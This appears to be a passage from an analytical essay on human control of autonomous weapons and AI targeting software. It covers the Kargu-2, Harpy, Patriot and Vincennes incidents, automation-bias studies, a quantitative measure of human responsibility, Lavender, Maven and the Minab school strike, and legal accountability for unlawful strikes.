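The Turkish Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone, became famous for attacks in Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on fighting the previous year, in which forces allied to the Tripoli government pursued commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel wrote that drones, or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", had hunted down troops and supply convoys. It added that these systems were programmed to attack without needing a data connection to an operator.

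The panel's report is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya and that the panel thought it could attack on its own, but it does not establish that one did. The panel did not describe a strike in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, say what mode its users had selected, or identify anyone it had killed. The sentence about the hunt also covers ordinary remotely controlled drones. News stories about the first killing by an autonomous drone therefore went well beyond the report. STM, the manufacturer, later said that an operator has to give the command to attack.

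Russia's V2U drone may come closer to removing the human. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that it carried a computer for finding and selecting targets, and that it seemed to navigate by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the ground. Investigators can learn from recovered equipment what a drone was able to do, but they can't easily tell whether an operator approved its last attack.

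CSIS wrote in June 2026 that nobody had fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone or other platform, though Russia had come closest with the V2U. CSIS used the term for a machine that can take a goal, plan its route, navigate without satellites, find and identify a target and choose how to strike it. But it also wrote in the same paper that Russia was already fielding "fully autonomous systems", which is hard to reconcile with the first claim unless "fully autonomous" means something less than "end-to-end".

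Even if the stricter statement is true, some existing weapons count as autonomous under other definitions. A Harpy cannot choose between several ways of attacking and follows a patrol that people have programmed, so it would fail CSIS's test. But it selects and engages a target without further human intervention, which meets the Pentagon's and the Red Cross's definitions. A weapon can therefore leave its user no chance to intervene even if it lacks most of the abilities on CSIS's list.

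### The people around a drone

Drone warfare today also takes a lot of people. According to CSIS, in a typical strike by either side in Ukraine, each drone has a pilot, another operator monitors the sensors and watches for jamming, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack. Hitting a target with one first-person-view drone, flown through a video headset, takes three to six people.

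This is strong evidence against the idea that drones have already removed people from war, but weaker evidence that people control a particular strike. The engineer's work is essential but gives the engineer no say over the target, and even a Harpy needs a launch crew. The heavy demand for personnel also gives armies a reason to automate, and CSIS argues that software is the only way to reduce it. If one person launches ten drones that find their own targets, part of the savings will come from needing fewer of the pilots who now watch the last seconds of each attack.

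A broken link also stops information from reaching the supervisor. After the Tornado's loss, commanders knew something had gone wrong and could change their orders. If a drone that is out of contact strikes an ambulance, its users may never find out, and may launch twenty more with the same fault. Scharre notes that different soldiers are unlikely to make exactly the same mistake, but identical machines can all make it. For weapons that destroy themselves in a single attack, the supervisor's best chance to intervene is before the next launch, which requires another way to learn what the last one hit.

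### What people still choose

The cases leave people with quite different decisions:

| Case | What people still chose | Chance to stop it | View it best supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | When to turn the mode on, and what counts as a threat | Seconds at most | The human's role changes |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Whether to fire | About a minute, with poor information | The human stays but hardly decides |
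| Patriot and the F/A-18 | The mode, and when to ready the launchers | Until the interceptor hit | The human stays but hardly decides |
| Drone with terminal guidance | The individual target | Until the link fails | The human's role changes |
| Harpy | Area, time and type of radar | None once it is out of contact | The human is removed from the choice of a particular target |
| Kargu-2 or V2U searching alone | Area, time and perhaps type of target | None without a link | The human is removed from the choice of a particular target |

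The last column involves some judgement. McFarland would put the Harpy with Phalanx, because people set the rules for both, and Asaro would say that both remove the human. The two systems differ in how much the user knows. A ship's officer can see what is around the ship and turn Phalanx off when the danger has passed, while the Harpy's crew has only the information it had at launch.

In all six cases someone chose a mode or when to activate the system, but that choice is a real decision only if the person understands what it will set off. The officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. A warning that the order would release a missile might have improved human control more than adding another person at the console.

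## Whether approving a machine's recommendation is a human decision

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis system, but people decided to fire. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Within about seven minutes the crew had labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter, sent radio warnings that got no answer, and launched two missiles.

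Captain Will Rogers gave the order after his crew told him that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing the whole time while it flew in a civilian air route and sent a civilian identification code. One sailor had reported a military code, perhaps because his equipment was still set to pick up signals from the airport. The display gave altitude as a plain number, so someone had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to unconsciously distort the data.

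The recordings suggest that the computer's data were right and people misread them, contrary to P. W. Singer's account of a crew that trusted its computer too much. In the Tornado case, the computer was wrong and the crew accepted its answer. Both crews were in the loop, and neither the ship nor the battery would have fired without its crew.

People can also make this kind of mistake without a computer. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts put the enemy close by, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that could flag contradictions between the reports might have helped him, but he would not let it make the decision.

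Ramos was also approving a recommendation, from his own men, and he told his commander at once that the decision was his. Officers routinely approve recommendations. The fact that software proposed a target therefore doesn't by itself stop the approval from being a human decision. A better test is whether the approver would have refused a bad recommendation. That depends on what the approver knows, how much time they have and whether they can realistically refuse. Researchers can study at least some of this by experiment.

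### What experiments found

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran one of the largest studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), they tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then saw a suggestion attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

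People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If the same holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make them more prone to automation bias than no course. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and misidentifying an aircraft put no lives at risk.

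Colin Holbrook and colleagues tried to make the stakes feel more real in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Over 500 people, some in a laboratory and others online, played a drone operator. They saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one of the pictures again without its mark. They had to say whether it showed an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision. Their first answers were right about 70 per cent of the time, but their final ones were not much better than chance.

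The participants knew that the robot could be wrong, but not that its advice was random. They were also relying on a faint memory of a picture, so giving some weight to a second opinion was sensible. The experiment shows how easily advice can displace a weak judgement, but it is less informative about how advice would affect an analyst who has studied a building for an hour.

Deferring to a machine can be the right policy. Suppose an operator classifies vehicles correctly 70 per cent of the time and the software 90 per cent. An operator who overrules the software whenever they disagree will be right only 70 per cent of the time. Unless the operator can tell which disagreements are the software's mistakes, the best strategy is to approve everything. Doing so would save lives, but the operator would contribute nothing to the decisions.

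Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that developers optimise many large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for user engagement, which can encourage people to defer to the models' answers. It also argues that the usual tests of these models show little about how people use them under time pressure in a military hierarchy. A high score on a test of the model alone wouldn't show whether a tired captain, with a general waiting for an answer, would notice a mistake in the model's summary.

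### A measure of the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate an operator's *causal responsibility*, meaning the operator's actual influence on outcomes. They distinguish this from legal or moral blame and from the duties an employer assigns, which an operator can hold in full while having very little influence.

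The measure uses *entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. If Z is the outcome, strike or no strike, and Y is the machine's classification, the human share is

H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

The fraction's denominator is the uncertainty about the outcome before the machine's classification is known, and its numerator is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The full version takes account of everything the machine measured, analysed and selected, but it reduces to this one for a weapon that only labels objects as targets or non-targets. The share is 0 if the label always determines the outcome and 1 if the label doesn't help predict it.

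In a simplified case, the machine recommends a strike half the time and the operator overrides it 2 per cent of the time in each direction. Strikes and non-strikes are then equally likely, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, there is a 98 per cent chance that the outcome will match it, and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14 bits

The operator's share is therefore about 14 per cent. Other override rates give these results:

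| Overrides in each direction | Uncertainty that remains | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 bits | 0% |
| 2% | 0.14 bits | 14% |
| 20% | 0.72 bits | 72% |
| 50% | 1 bit | 100% |
| Always | 0 bits | 0% |

The last two rows show how much the measure differs from good judgement in the ordinary sense. An operator who ignores the screen and tosses a coin gets the highest possible score. One who always does the opposite of the machine's recommendation scores 0, because the recommendation still predicts the outcome perfectly.

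The measure also doesn't distinguish checking from not checking. One analyst might investigate every recommendation for an hour and reject 2 per cent as wrong. Another might mean to approve everything but press the wrong key 2 per cent of the time. Both score 14 per cent, although only the first would have caught a hospital on the list. Because the score is an average, it also doesn't show whether a particular strike depended on the operator.

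The result also depends on which cases the auditor counts. If the auditor counts only the targets that the software recommended, Y never varies, and an approver who rejects 2 per cent of them scores 100 per cent. The auditor also has to count the buildings and people that the software passed over. Otherwise the result omits the software's largest contribution, which is narrowing a city down to a list.

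Douer and Meyer used the measure to model an operator who makes the final decision on every shot. The operator and the machine observe different properties of an object, such as its appearance and its radio emissions, and the operator combines both sets of observations perfectly. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the human share fell below 20 per cent. When it was three times as good, the share was close to 0. The model assumes an ideal operator who knows exactly how reliable the machine is, so the low share reflects a rational response to a better machine rather than laziness or bias.

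The model gave the same score whether the operator had to approve a shot or only had the power to stop it. The operator has the same information and final say in both arrangements, and the only difference is whether the shot goes ahead if the operator does nothing. The score doesn't account for time, which mattered most for the supervisor of a gun that fires within seconds. The result may be fair for an office where an analyst has hours to decide.

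A less obvious finding was that the human share rises when the operator and the designers disagree about values. With a machine three times as good as the operator, the share was under 10 per cent if operator and designers weighed mistakes alike, but between 40 and 50 per cent if their thresholds for calling something a target differed more than tenfold. An approver who considers a dead civilian far worse than a missed target will accept fewer of the machine's recommendations, even knowing that the machine is better at identifying targets. An armed force that wanted approvers to matter could therefore tell them to apply a stricter standard than the software does, though they would then miss more real targets.

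In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Douer and Meyer found that the model predicted people's behaviour well, except that people who were poor at the task relied too little on a machine that was much better than they were. Holbrook's participants did the opposite, which suggests that people misjudge machines in both directions. This is a good reason to give approvers accurate figures on how often a system fails.

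Such figures can vary a lot with conditions. Maven, the main American targeting software, correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. These figures are too old to describe the software now, but an analyst in 2024 with a clear view of the same picture should mostly have trusted their own identification over Maven's.

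### Lavender and the Gospel

The most serious allegations about nominal approval concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli and Palestinian publication, on a system called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, and that it marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspects in the first weeks of the war.

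The officers said the army authorised them to adopt Lavender's lists after it checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent correct. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Confirming the target's sex could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man mistaken for a militant with the same name.

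Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or roughly 26 eight-hour shifts. With an error rate of 10 per cent, about 3,700 of the names would be wrong. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of people killed by mistake. Checking only each person's sex would leave nearly all of those errors in place.

The army denies using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It says the system is a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify that each target meets legal requirements and the army's own rules. Both accounts might be partly true if the rules required careful checks and some units skipped them under pressure, but the army has not released records that would settle this.

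If the officers are right, people made at least one real decision when they looked at the sample, judged one error in ten acceptable and told units to rely on the list. This decision belongs to Welsh's policy loop, where people set the rules, and McFarland would say that it made every later strike a human choice. But they chose to accept thousands of mistakes without knowing whom those mistakes would harm. The 20-second check could then make each strike look like an individual decision when it was mostly an application of that policy.

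Israel has been more open about a second system, the Gospel, which recommends buildings rather than people. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said that Israel had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new targeting machine produced 100 in a day, half of which the army attacked. People may have rejected the other half, but the army may instead have run out of aircraft or time, in which case the unattacked targets are not evidence of how critically anyone examined the list.

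In late 2023 the army said the Gospel's aim was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification made by a person. A complete match would give the person a share of 0 on Douer and Meyer's measure, whether the analysts copied the machine or worked separately and reached the same answer every time. If they worked separately, their agreement would be excellent evidence for the target. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would need to know whether the analysts saw the machine's answer before giving their own.

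### Maven in the war with Iran

American forces used similar software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, on a much larger scale in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The system combines satellite pictures, sensor data and intelligence reports. In a video described by KTVZ, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, showed how it identifies possible targets and moves them into a "workflow" for commanders. He said people used to do this by moving detections between eight or nine systems by hand.

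IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* gives a hypothetical example of this kind of software, in which the screen shows a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. The analyst picks a target, and the software proposes which aircraft and bombs to use. Even the harm estimate, which an approver might use to question a target, comes from the same system that proposed the target.

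The US military has said publicly that it used AI in the campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said that advanced AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. According to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, American forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April.

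A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. People could spend longer than that on each target because many of them worked in parallel and planners had prepared much of the list in advance. Usually, analysts nominate a target, legal advisers review it and a senior commander, generally a three-star officer, approves it. Still, the rate gives some idea of how much checking the staff had to do and how little a commander could have known about most of the sites.

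### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while some later reports put the number of children at about 120. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), satellite pictures show that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015, and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016.

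A preliminary American investigation found the United States responsible. The New York Times (2026) reported that officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems did not share information.

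Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites unnamed sources who told CNN that senior commanders, in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the warnings were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

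If that is correct, in both the Minab and Vincennes cases people went ahead despite information in a system that should have made them stop. The Minab warnings were less specific, since they were about old data and not about children in the building, but the commanders needed to check old data. Bypassing the warnings would be a human decision by any standard, unlike an approval by someone who had no reason to doubt the label on the screen.

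AI's role in the strike is much less certain. American forces used Maven in the campaign, and their procedures required people to approve targets, but nobody has publicly established that Maven suggested the school, ranked it or passed on its coordinates. According to Gizmodo's *Outdated targeting data blamed for strike on Iranian school*, officials told the Times that AI was "unlikely" to have been the cause and suggested human error. The Pentagon has not said who approved the target.

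Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argues from interviews with former officials and others that the site would have been on a list people had compiled over decades. In this account, Maven is mostly useful for unknown or moving targets, and AI might have prevented the strike. Software can compare old and new satellite pictures pixel by pixel, and an internet search would have found the school. Human reviewers should have looked at the target again in the day or two before the attack, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison of the satellite pictures.

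Other accounts give Maven a larger role. The Inquirer's sources say that it suggested targets, issued precise coordinates and set priorities while planners prepared the campaign. Lawfare argues that poor data fed into a target-selection system likely led to the strike. These claims make it plausible that Maven processed the school as a target at some point, but they don't show that the software made the mistake. If it only repeated a wrong entry from an older database, a paper list drawn from that database would have contained the same error.

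Maven could still have contributed indirectly. When software lets commanders strike many more targets, analysts have more to verify before the first missiles launch. One person familiar with the targeting process told the Inquirer that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the staff, and others said old targets may not have been vetted again. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, has said the biggest challenge is supplying the software with current, accurate data. Still, people chose the pace of the opening attack, and commanders with the same software could have struck fewer sites on the first day and rechecked each one.

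A full account may take a long time. Cohen reports that the investigating officer submitted findings to Central Command in April, and that by early July the military had not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. On 20 October the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the investigation was still under way (transcribed in Rupar 2026).

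Even a full investigation might not determine the software's role in a strike if nobody kept the right records. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether it had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. A useful record would show what the software recommended, what the approver saw, how long they looked at it and which warnings they dismissed. Without such a record, nobody can prove whether AI was to blame for a strike.

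The strike also made the argument in Washington about human approval more urgent. On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), listed witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Minab supports that general warning, because approval did fail there, but it doesn't yet support the more specific claim that people failed because a machine was recommending the targets.

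### Counting the software as a weapon

One proposed response, from CSIS, would extend the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon to the software that commands munitions. The Pentagon's tests and safeguards for autonomous weapons would then apply to that software as well as to drones.

This would close a gap in testing. If a program assigns 500 drones to 500 vehicles and each drone flies to its assigned point, testing a drone would show whether it flies accurately, but not how well the program distinguishes an army truck from a bus. CSIS also points out that the White House's June memorandum requires AI systems themselves to be controllable, so that people can monitor and correct what they do. CSIS urges the US military to start experimenting with autonomy now, and is not trying to slow it down.

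The change's effect on Maven is less clear. The proposed definition keeps the directive's phrase "without further intervention", so it would exclude software whose every recommendation needs a person's approval. Yet CSIS also writes that the directive would cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would include Maven, and perhaps a program that schedules fuel deliveries for bombers. A rule that covered both would leave the Pentagon's testers very little time for each system.

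David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the *kill chain*, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, and AI that controls it. On this view, Maven is a planning tool as long as people decide what to strike, and calling it a weapon would confuse advice with the means of attack. This objection is sound when approvers examine the advice. It is much weaker when an approver has 20 seconds and no other source of information, because the software then largely controls the kill chain, even if its official role is to support it.

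The new label could also help careless approvers avoid blame for bad strikes. If the Pentagon classed Maven as an autonomous weapon, a commander who had approved a bad target might argue that the weapon had selected it. This would be the reverse of Elish's crumple zone, in which operators take too much of the blame for a machine.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, sees a gap in the rules on AI used to develop targets, but would fill it differently. He wants the Pentagon to stop describing AI by the human's place in a loop, because the phrase sets no standard for how much a person must contribute and whether a person is in the loop depends on how the task is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but only on the loop if the task is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Similarly, a commander who approves a list of targets is in the loop for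 each strike but may have had no part in choosing which buildings to list. DiNapoli would require meaningful human control through different means at different stages, from the software's development to its use.

For old data, this could mean replacing a warning with a lock. The software would not send a target for approval until an analyst had looked at a recent picture of the site and recorded what was there. Commanders would need a way to override the lock when a missile launcher was about to fire, but there would be time to check a building that had stood in the same place for ten years.

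## Who answers for an unlawful strike

If autonomy only moves human choices to an earlier stage, someone who made those choices should be able to answer for a strike that kills the wrong person. If it takes the choice of target away from people, there may be nobody to hold responsible, as Sparrow feared. And if a person stays at the console but decides almost nothing, that person may take the blame for other people's choices, which Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

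An unlawful strike can lead to a criminal conviction, reparation by a state, or military discipline. Convicting an individual of a war crime usually requires proof of what that person intended and knew. A state answers for its armed forces' violations of international law, so a claimant seeking reparation doesn't have to identify the guilty officer or, for most rules, prove what anyone intended. An armed force can investigate its own members and punish carelessness that falls well short of a war crime, but it is judging itself. After the F/A-18's loss, for example, an Army board and Central Command disagreed over whether an officer deserved a reprimand.

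A strike can be unlawful without being a crime. *Duty of commanders*, in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, explains that a commander may violate the law of armed conflict through conduct that is not a war crime under the International Criminal Court's definitions. Criminal law has never covered every unlawful death, and some of the worry about autonomous weapons comes from expecting it to.

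### Intent, command and precautions

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person is guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge, unless a special rule applies. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge includes awareness of a circumstance, such as that a truck's driver is a civilian. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means that the accused lacked that intent or knowledge. A soldier who destroys a bus in the honest belief that it is carrying troops has therefore not committed the crime of intentionally attacking civilians, even if the belief was careless.

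The law is less settled for someone who sees a serious risk and goes ahead. According to Case Matrix Network, trial judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for unlawful killing but gross negligence was not, whereas Article 30 includes neither. Badar cites the law professor Kai Ambos, who thinks some forms of conscious risk-taking may still fall within the article. This matters for autonomous weapons because the people who launch them often know the error rate but not which vehicle the weapon will hit by mistake.

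Article 28 sets a lower standard for commanders. A military commander is liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them or report them for investigation. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than knowledge, which makes Article 28 an attractive basis for prosecuting an officer whose drone kills civilians. Marta Bo notes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that many lawyers think commanders' liability would close any accountability gap.

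Article 28 concerns crimes that subordinates commit, and a drone cannot commit one because it has no intent or knowledge in the legal sense. Without a subordinate's crime, the commander has nothing to answer for under the article. A court that treated the drone as a subordinate anyway would be convicting an officer of a war crime for negligence when nobody had acted with criminal intent. It makes more sense to treat the officer as the user of a weapon and ask what that officer intended and knew. Article 28 would still apply between people, for instance to a colonel who ignores reports that a major is deliberately attacking civilians with drones.

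The duty to take precautions doesn't depend on criminal intent. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, applies to people who "plan or decide upon an attack". They must take every feasible step to check that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) explains that the duty to verify requires diligence, not a perfect result. An army does not need the most advanced sensors, but it must use the best information reasonably available and look for more when in doubt. Bombing on mere suspicion violates the law. If time passes between the plan and the attack, the attacker must check that the target is still military.

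### One truck, three arrangements

Suppose an army sends small attack drones to hunt enemy supply trucks on a valley road. One drone destroys a truck full of flour and kills the driver. The truck is an old army model that a bakery bought at auction, and from the air it looks just like the enemy's.

The company that developed the software had tested it on second-hand army trucks, found that it labelled 15 per cent of them as military, and reported this in an annex to its test results. The major who planned the attack received only a summary, which gave a 2 per cent error rate for civilian vehicles in general. An intelligence officer knew that ten second-hand army trucks used the road every morning, but the major had not asked, and the officer had not thought to mention it. A sergeant was working at the console.

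With an error rate of 2 per cent, the chance that the software would mislabel at least one of the ten trucks is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. With the annex's rate of 15 per cent, it is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent. Both figures assume that the software's mistakes are independent. The major could have worked out the higher figure only by combining what the company knew with what the intelligence officer knew.

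**If the sergeant approves each strike**, the software marks the truck as military and waits for approval. The developers chose the training data and the major chose the road and the hours, but the sergeant chooses to destroy this truck. A prosecutor would therefore start with the sergeant and have to prove that the sergeant knew the truck was civilian. A recording of the sergeant saying "that's the bakery's truck" would be strong evidence. Without such evidence, the label on the screen is a good defence, because it readily explains an honest mistake.

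It is disputed whether a sergeant who had serious doubts but approved the strike anyway would satisfy Article 30. The sergeant would more clearly have breached Article 57, since doubt triggers the duty to find out more. To convict the major, a prosecutor would have to prove either that the major knowingly ordered attacks on civilian trucks or that the sergeant committed a crime that the major should have known about. The second option relies on Article 28, which does not apply if the sergeant made an honest mistake.

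**If the sergeant can only stop the strike**, the software gives ten seconds' notice and then attacks unless the sergeant intervenes. The major's choices matter more here, because the major turned on this mode and decided how many drones the sergeant had to watch. The sergeant would be charged with failing to act. Bo expects such cases to become more common as people move into supervision. The prosecutor would have to prove that the sergeant had a duty to intervene, had enough time and a working link, knew the truck was civilian and let the attack continue. Even then, because the Rome Statute has no general rule on crimes of omission, the sergeant's lawyer could argue that someone who launched nothing did not carry out an attack.

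If the sergeant was looking at another drone's video, there is almost certainly no war crime. The army could discipline the sergeant for inattention, but it would also have to consider whether anyone could have watched that many screens. The major would be guilty of a war crime only if the major knew that the arrangement would lead to civilian trucks being destroyed.

**In the case where nobody can approve or stop the strike**, the major sends the drones out at 6:00 a.m. and they lose contact. At 7:40, one of them finds the bakery's truck. The sergeant loaded the drones and entered the major's settings but knew nothing that would support a charge. The major chose the area, time and type of target but never saw the truck.

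The prosecutor would first have to establish that the strike was the major's act. Bo cites the law professor Paola Gaeta, who finds this unclear when an attack results from a failure of the machine. The Red Cross's view that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon gives a sensible answer, which is that the major attacked at six o'clock. The major's state of mind would be harder to prove. A major who had seen only the summary and knew about the ten trucks would have expected an 18 per cent chance of a mistake, which is hardly awareness that a mistake will happen in the ordinary course of events. A major who had also read the annex would have expected an 80 per cent chance. That would make a stronger case, but the defence could still argue that the major was aiming at military trucks and knew only that a mistake was likely.

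Another possible charge is launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. One driver's death might not meet that test if the drones also destroyed an important military convoy.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, Saxon (2016) warns that proving a guilty mind may become impossible once machines act too fast for people to supervise them. This is true of the sergeant with ten seconds to respond, but the major may have had all night to think about the attack. The major's guilt is still difficult to prove because the major knew at most an error rate and nothing about this particular truck.

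The case against the major would be stronger if a patrol reported the driver's death to the major that afternoon and the major sent the drones out the next morning with the same settings. The major would then know that the software mistook bakery trucks for military ones. But if nobody checks what the drones hit, each launch looks as innocent as the first. Article 30 therefore gives commanders an incentive to avoid learning about mistakes, because not knowing makes them harder to convict.

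The developers made the same choices and knew the same facts in all three arrangements. A prosecutor would have to connect their work to an armed conflict that may not have begun when they did it. Charging them as accomplices would generally require proof that they meant to help commit a crime, and there was no such crime if the sergeant and the major committed none. If the developers had hidden the 15 per cent figure to win the contract, a court might convict them of fraud, but it would still be hard to convict them of a war crime.

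The case against the state is simpler. Its army had the annex and knew about the bakery's trucks, but failed to connect the two. Quéguiner argues that the duty to verify targets requires circulating information quickly as well as collecting it. He adds that intelligence services are responsible for unreliable information, and planners for wrong decisions they make through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. The state therefore probably failed to do everything feasible to verify its targets, whichever mode the drones were in. Its position is worse if the army also had drones that would have let the sergeant check each truck but chose ones that nobody could stop. Removing the person from the console makes individual guilt harder to prove but does little to protect the state.

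### Developers and deployers

McFarland argues that when software takes over decisions an operator used to make, responsibility moves toward the people who develop the weapon and those who deploy it. Much of the law of attack assumes a soldier who chooses a target and then strikes it, and McFarland asks whether the operator still fills that role. Rethinking SLIC quotes McFarland and Tim McCormack, who write that a highly autonomous weapon may partly or fully displace combat personnel from their traditional roles, which may make it hard to ascribe unlawful acts to them or their commanders.

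The wording of Article 57 helps answer McFarland's question. When the sergeant approves each strike, he or she is clearly among those who "decide upon" the attack. That description no longer fits well when the sergeant can only stop a strike, but the article also requires an attack to be called off once the target is clearly civilian. It doesn't specify who must do this, so it is reasonable to apply the duty to anyone with the authority and practical ability to stop the attack. When nobody can stop the drones, the sergeant neither decides upon the attack nor can call it off. The major has planned and decided upon the attack in all three cases.

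The developers fit the article much less well. They determined which trucks the software would label as military, which is part of what a soldier does when choosing a target, but they did not plan an attack on this road. A reading of "plan" that included them might also include anyone who designs a fuse or a gunsight. It therefore seems that some moral responsibility moves to the developers, but existing law mostly leaves responsibility with the deployers.

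Laurie Blank, a law scholar at Emory University, calls the result "temporal accountability collapse", according to Responsible Statecraft. A person may make the relevant mistake while training the software, years before anyone dies, which makes it hard to trace the death back to that mistake. In the bakery case the link is easier to trace because the developers measured the problem and recorded it. The link would be much weaker if nobody had tested the software on second-hand trucks.

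Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, and this duty could cover the developers' part. A competent reviewer would have seen the annex and might have required a warning about former army trucks. However, the theologian Esther Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, writes that states have implemented the article poorly and that most have no mechanism for such reviews. Bo raises the possibility of holding individual programmers and reviewers criminally responsible, though the problems of knowledge and causation would remain.

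In practice, armies still expect the commander to answer for an unlawful strike. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, describes a hypothetical officer who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike. An ally's software has recommended the target with 94 per cent confidence, and the officer's lawyer has thirty seconds to give advice. The officer did not build or review the software and cannot fully audit it, but must take command responsibility for the strike. The article argues that published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for judging that officer.

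### Whether human error leaves the same gap

Human Rights Watch (2015) is concerned, among other things, that it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for the actions of fully autonomous weapons. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller (2023) thinks this objection overlooks how often nobody is criminally responsible already. In passages that Bo quotes, Heller gives the examples of a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions and a soldier who attacks a vehicle after genuinely mistaking it for an enemy tank. Neither is a crime, so autonomous weapons would be a particular problem only if they left nobody criminally responsible more often than human soldiers do. Heller expects machines to become better at recognising targets, so he thinks they would make fewer such mistakes.

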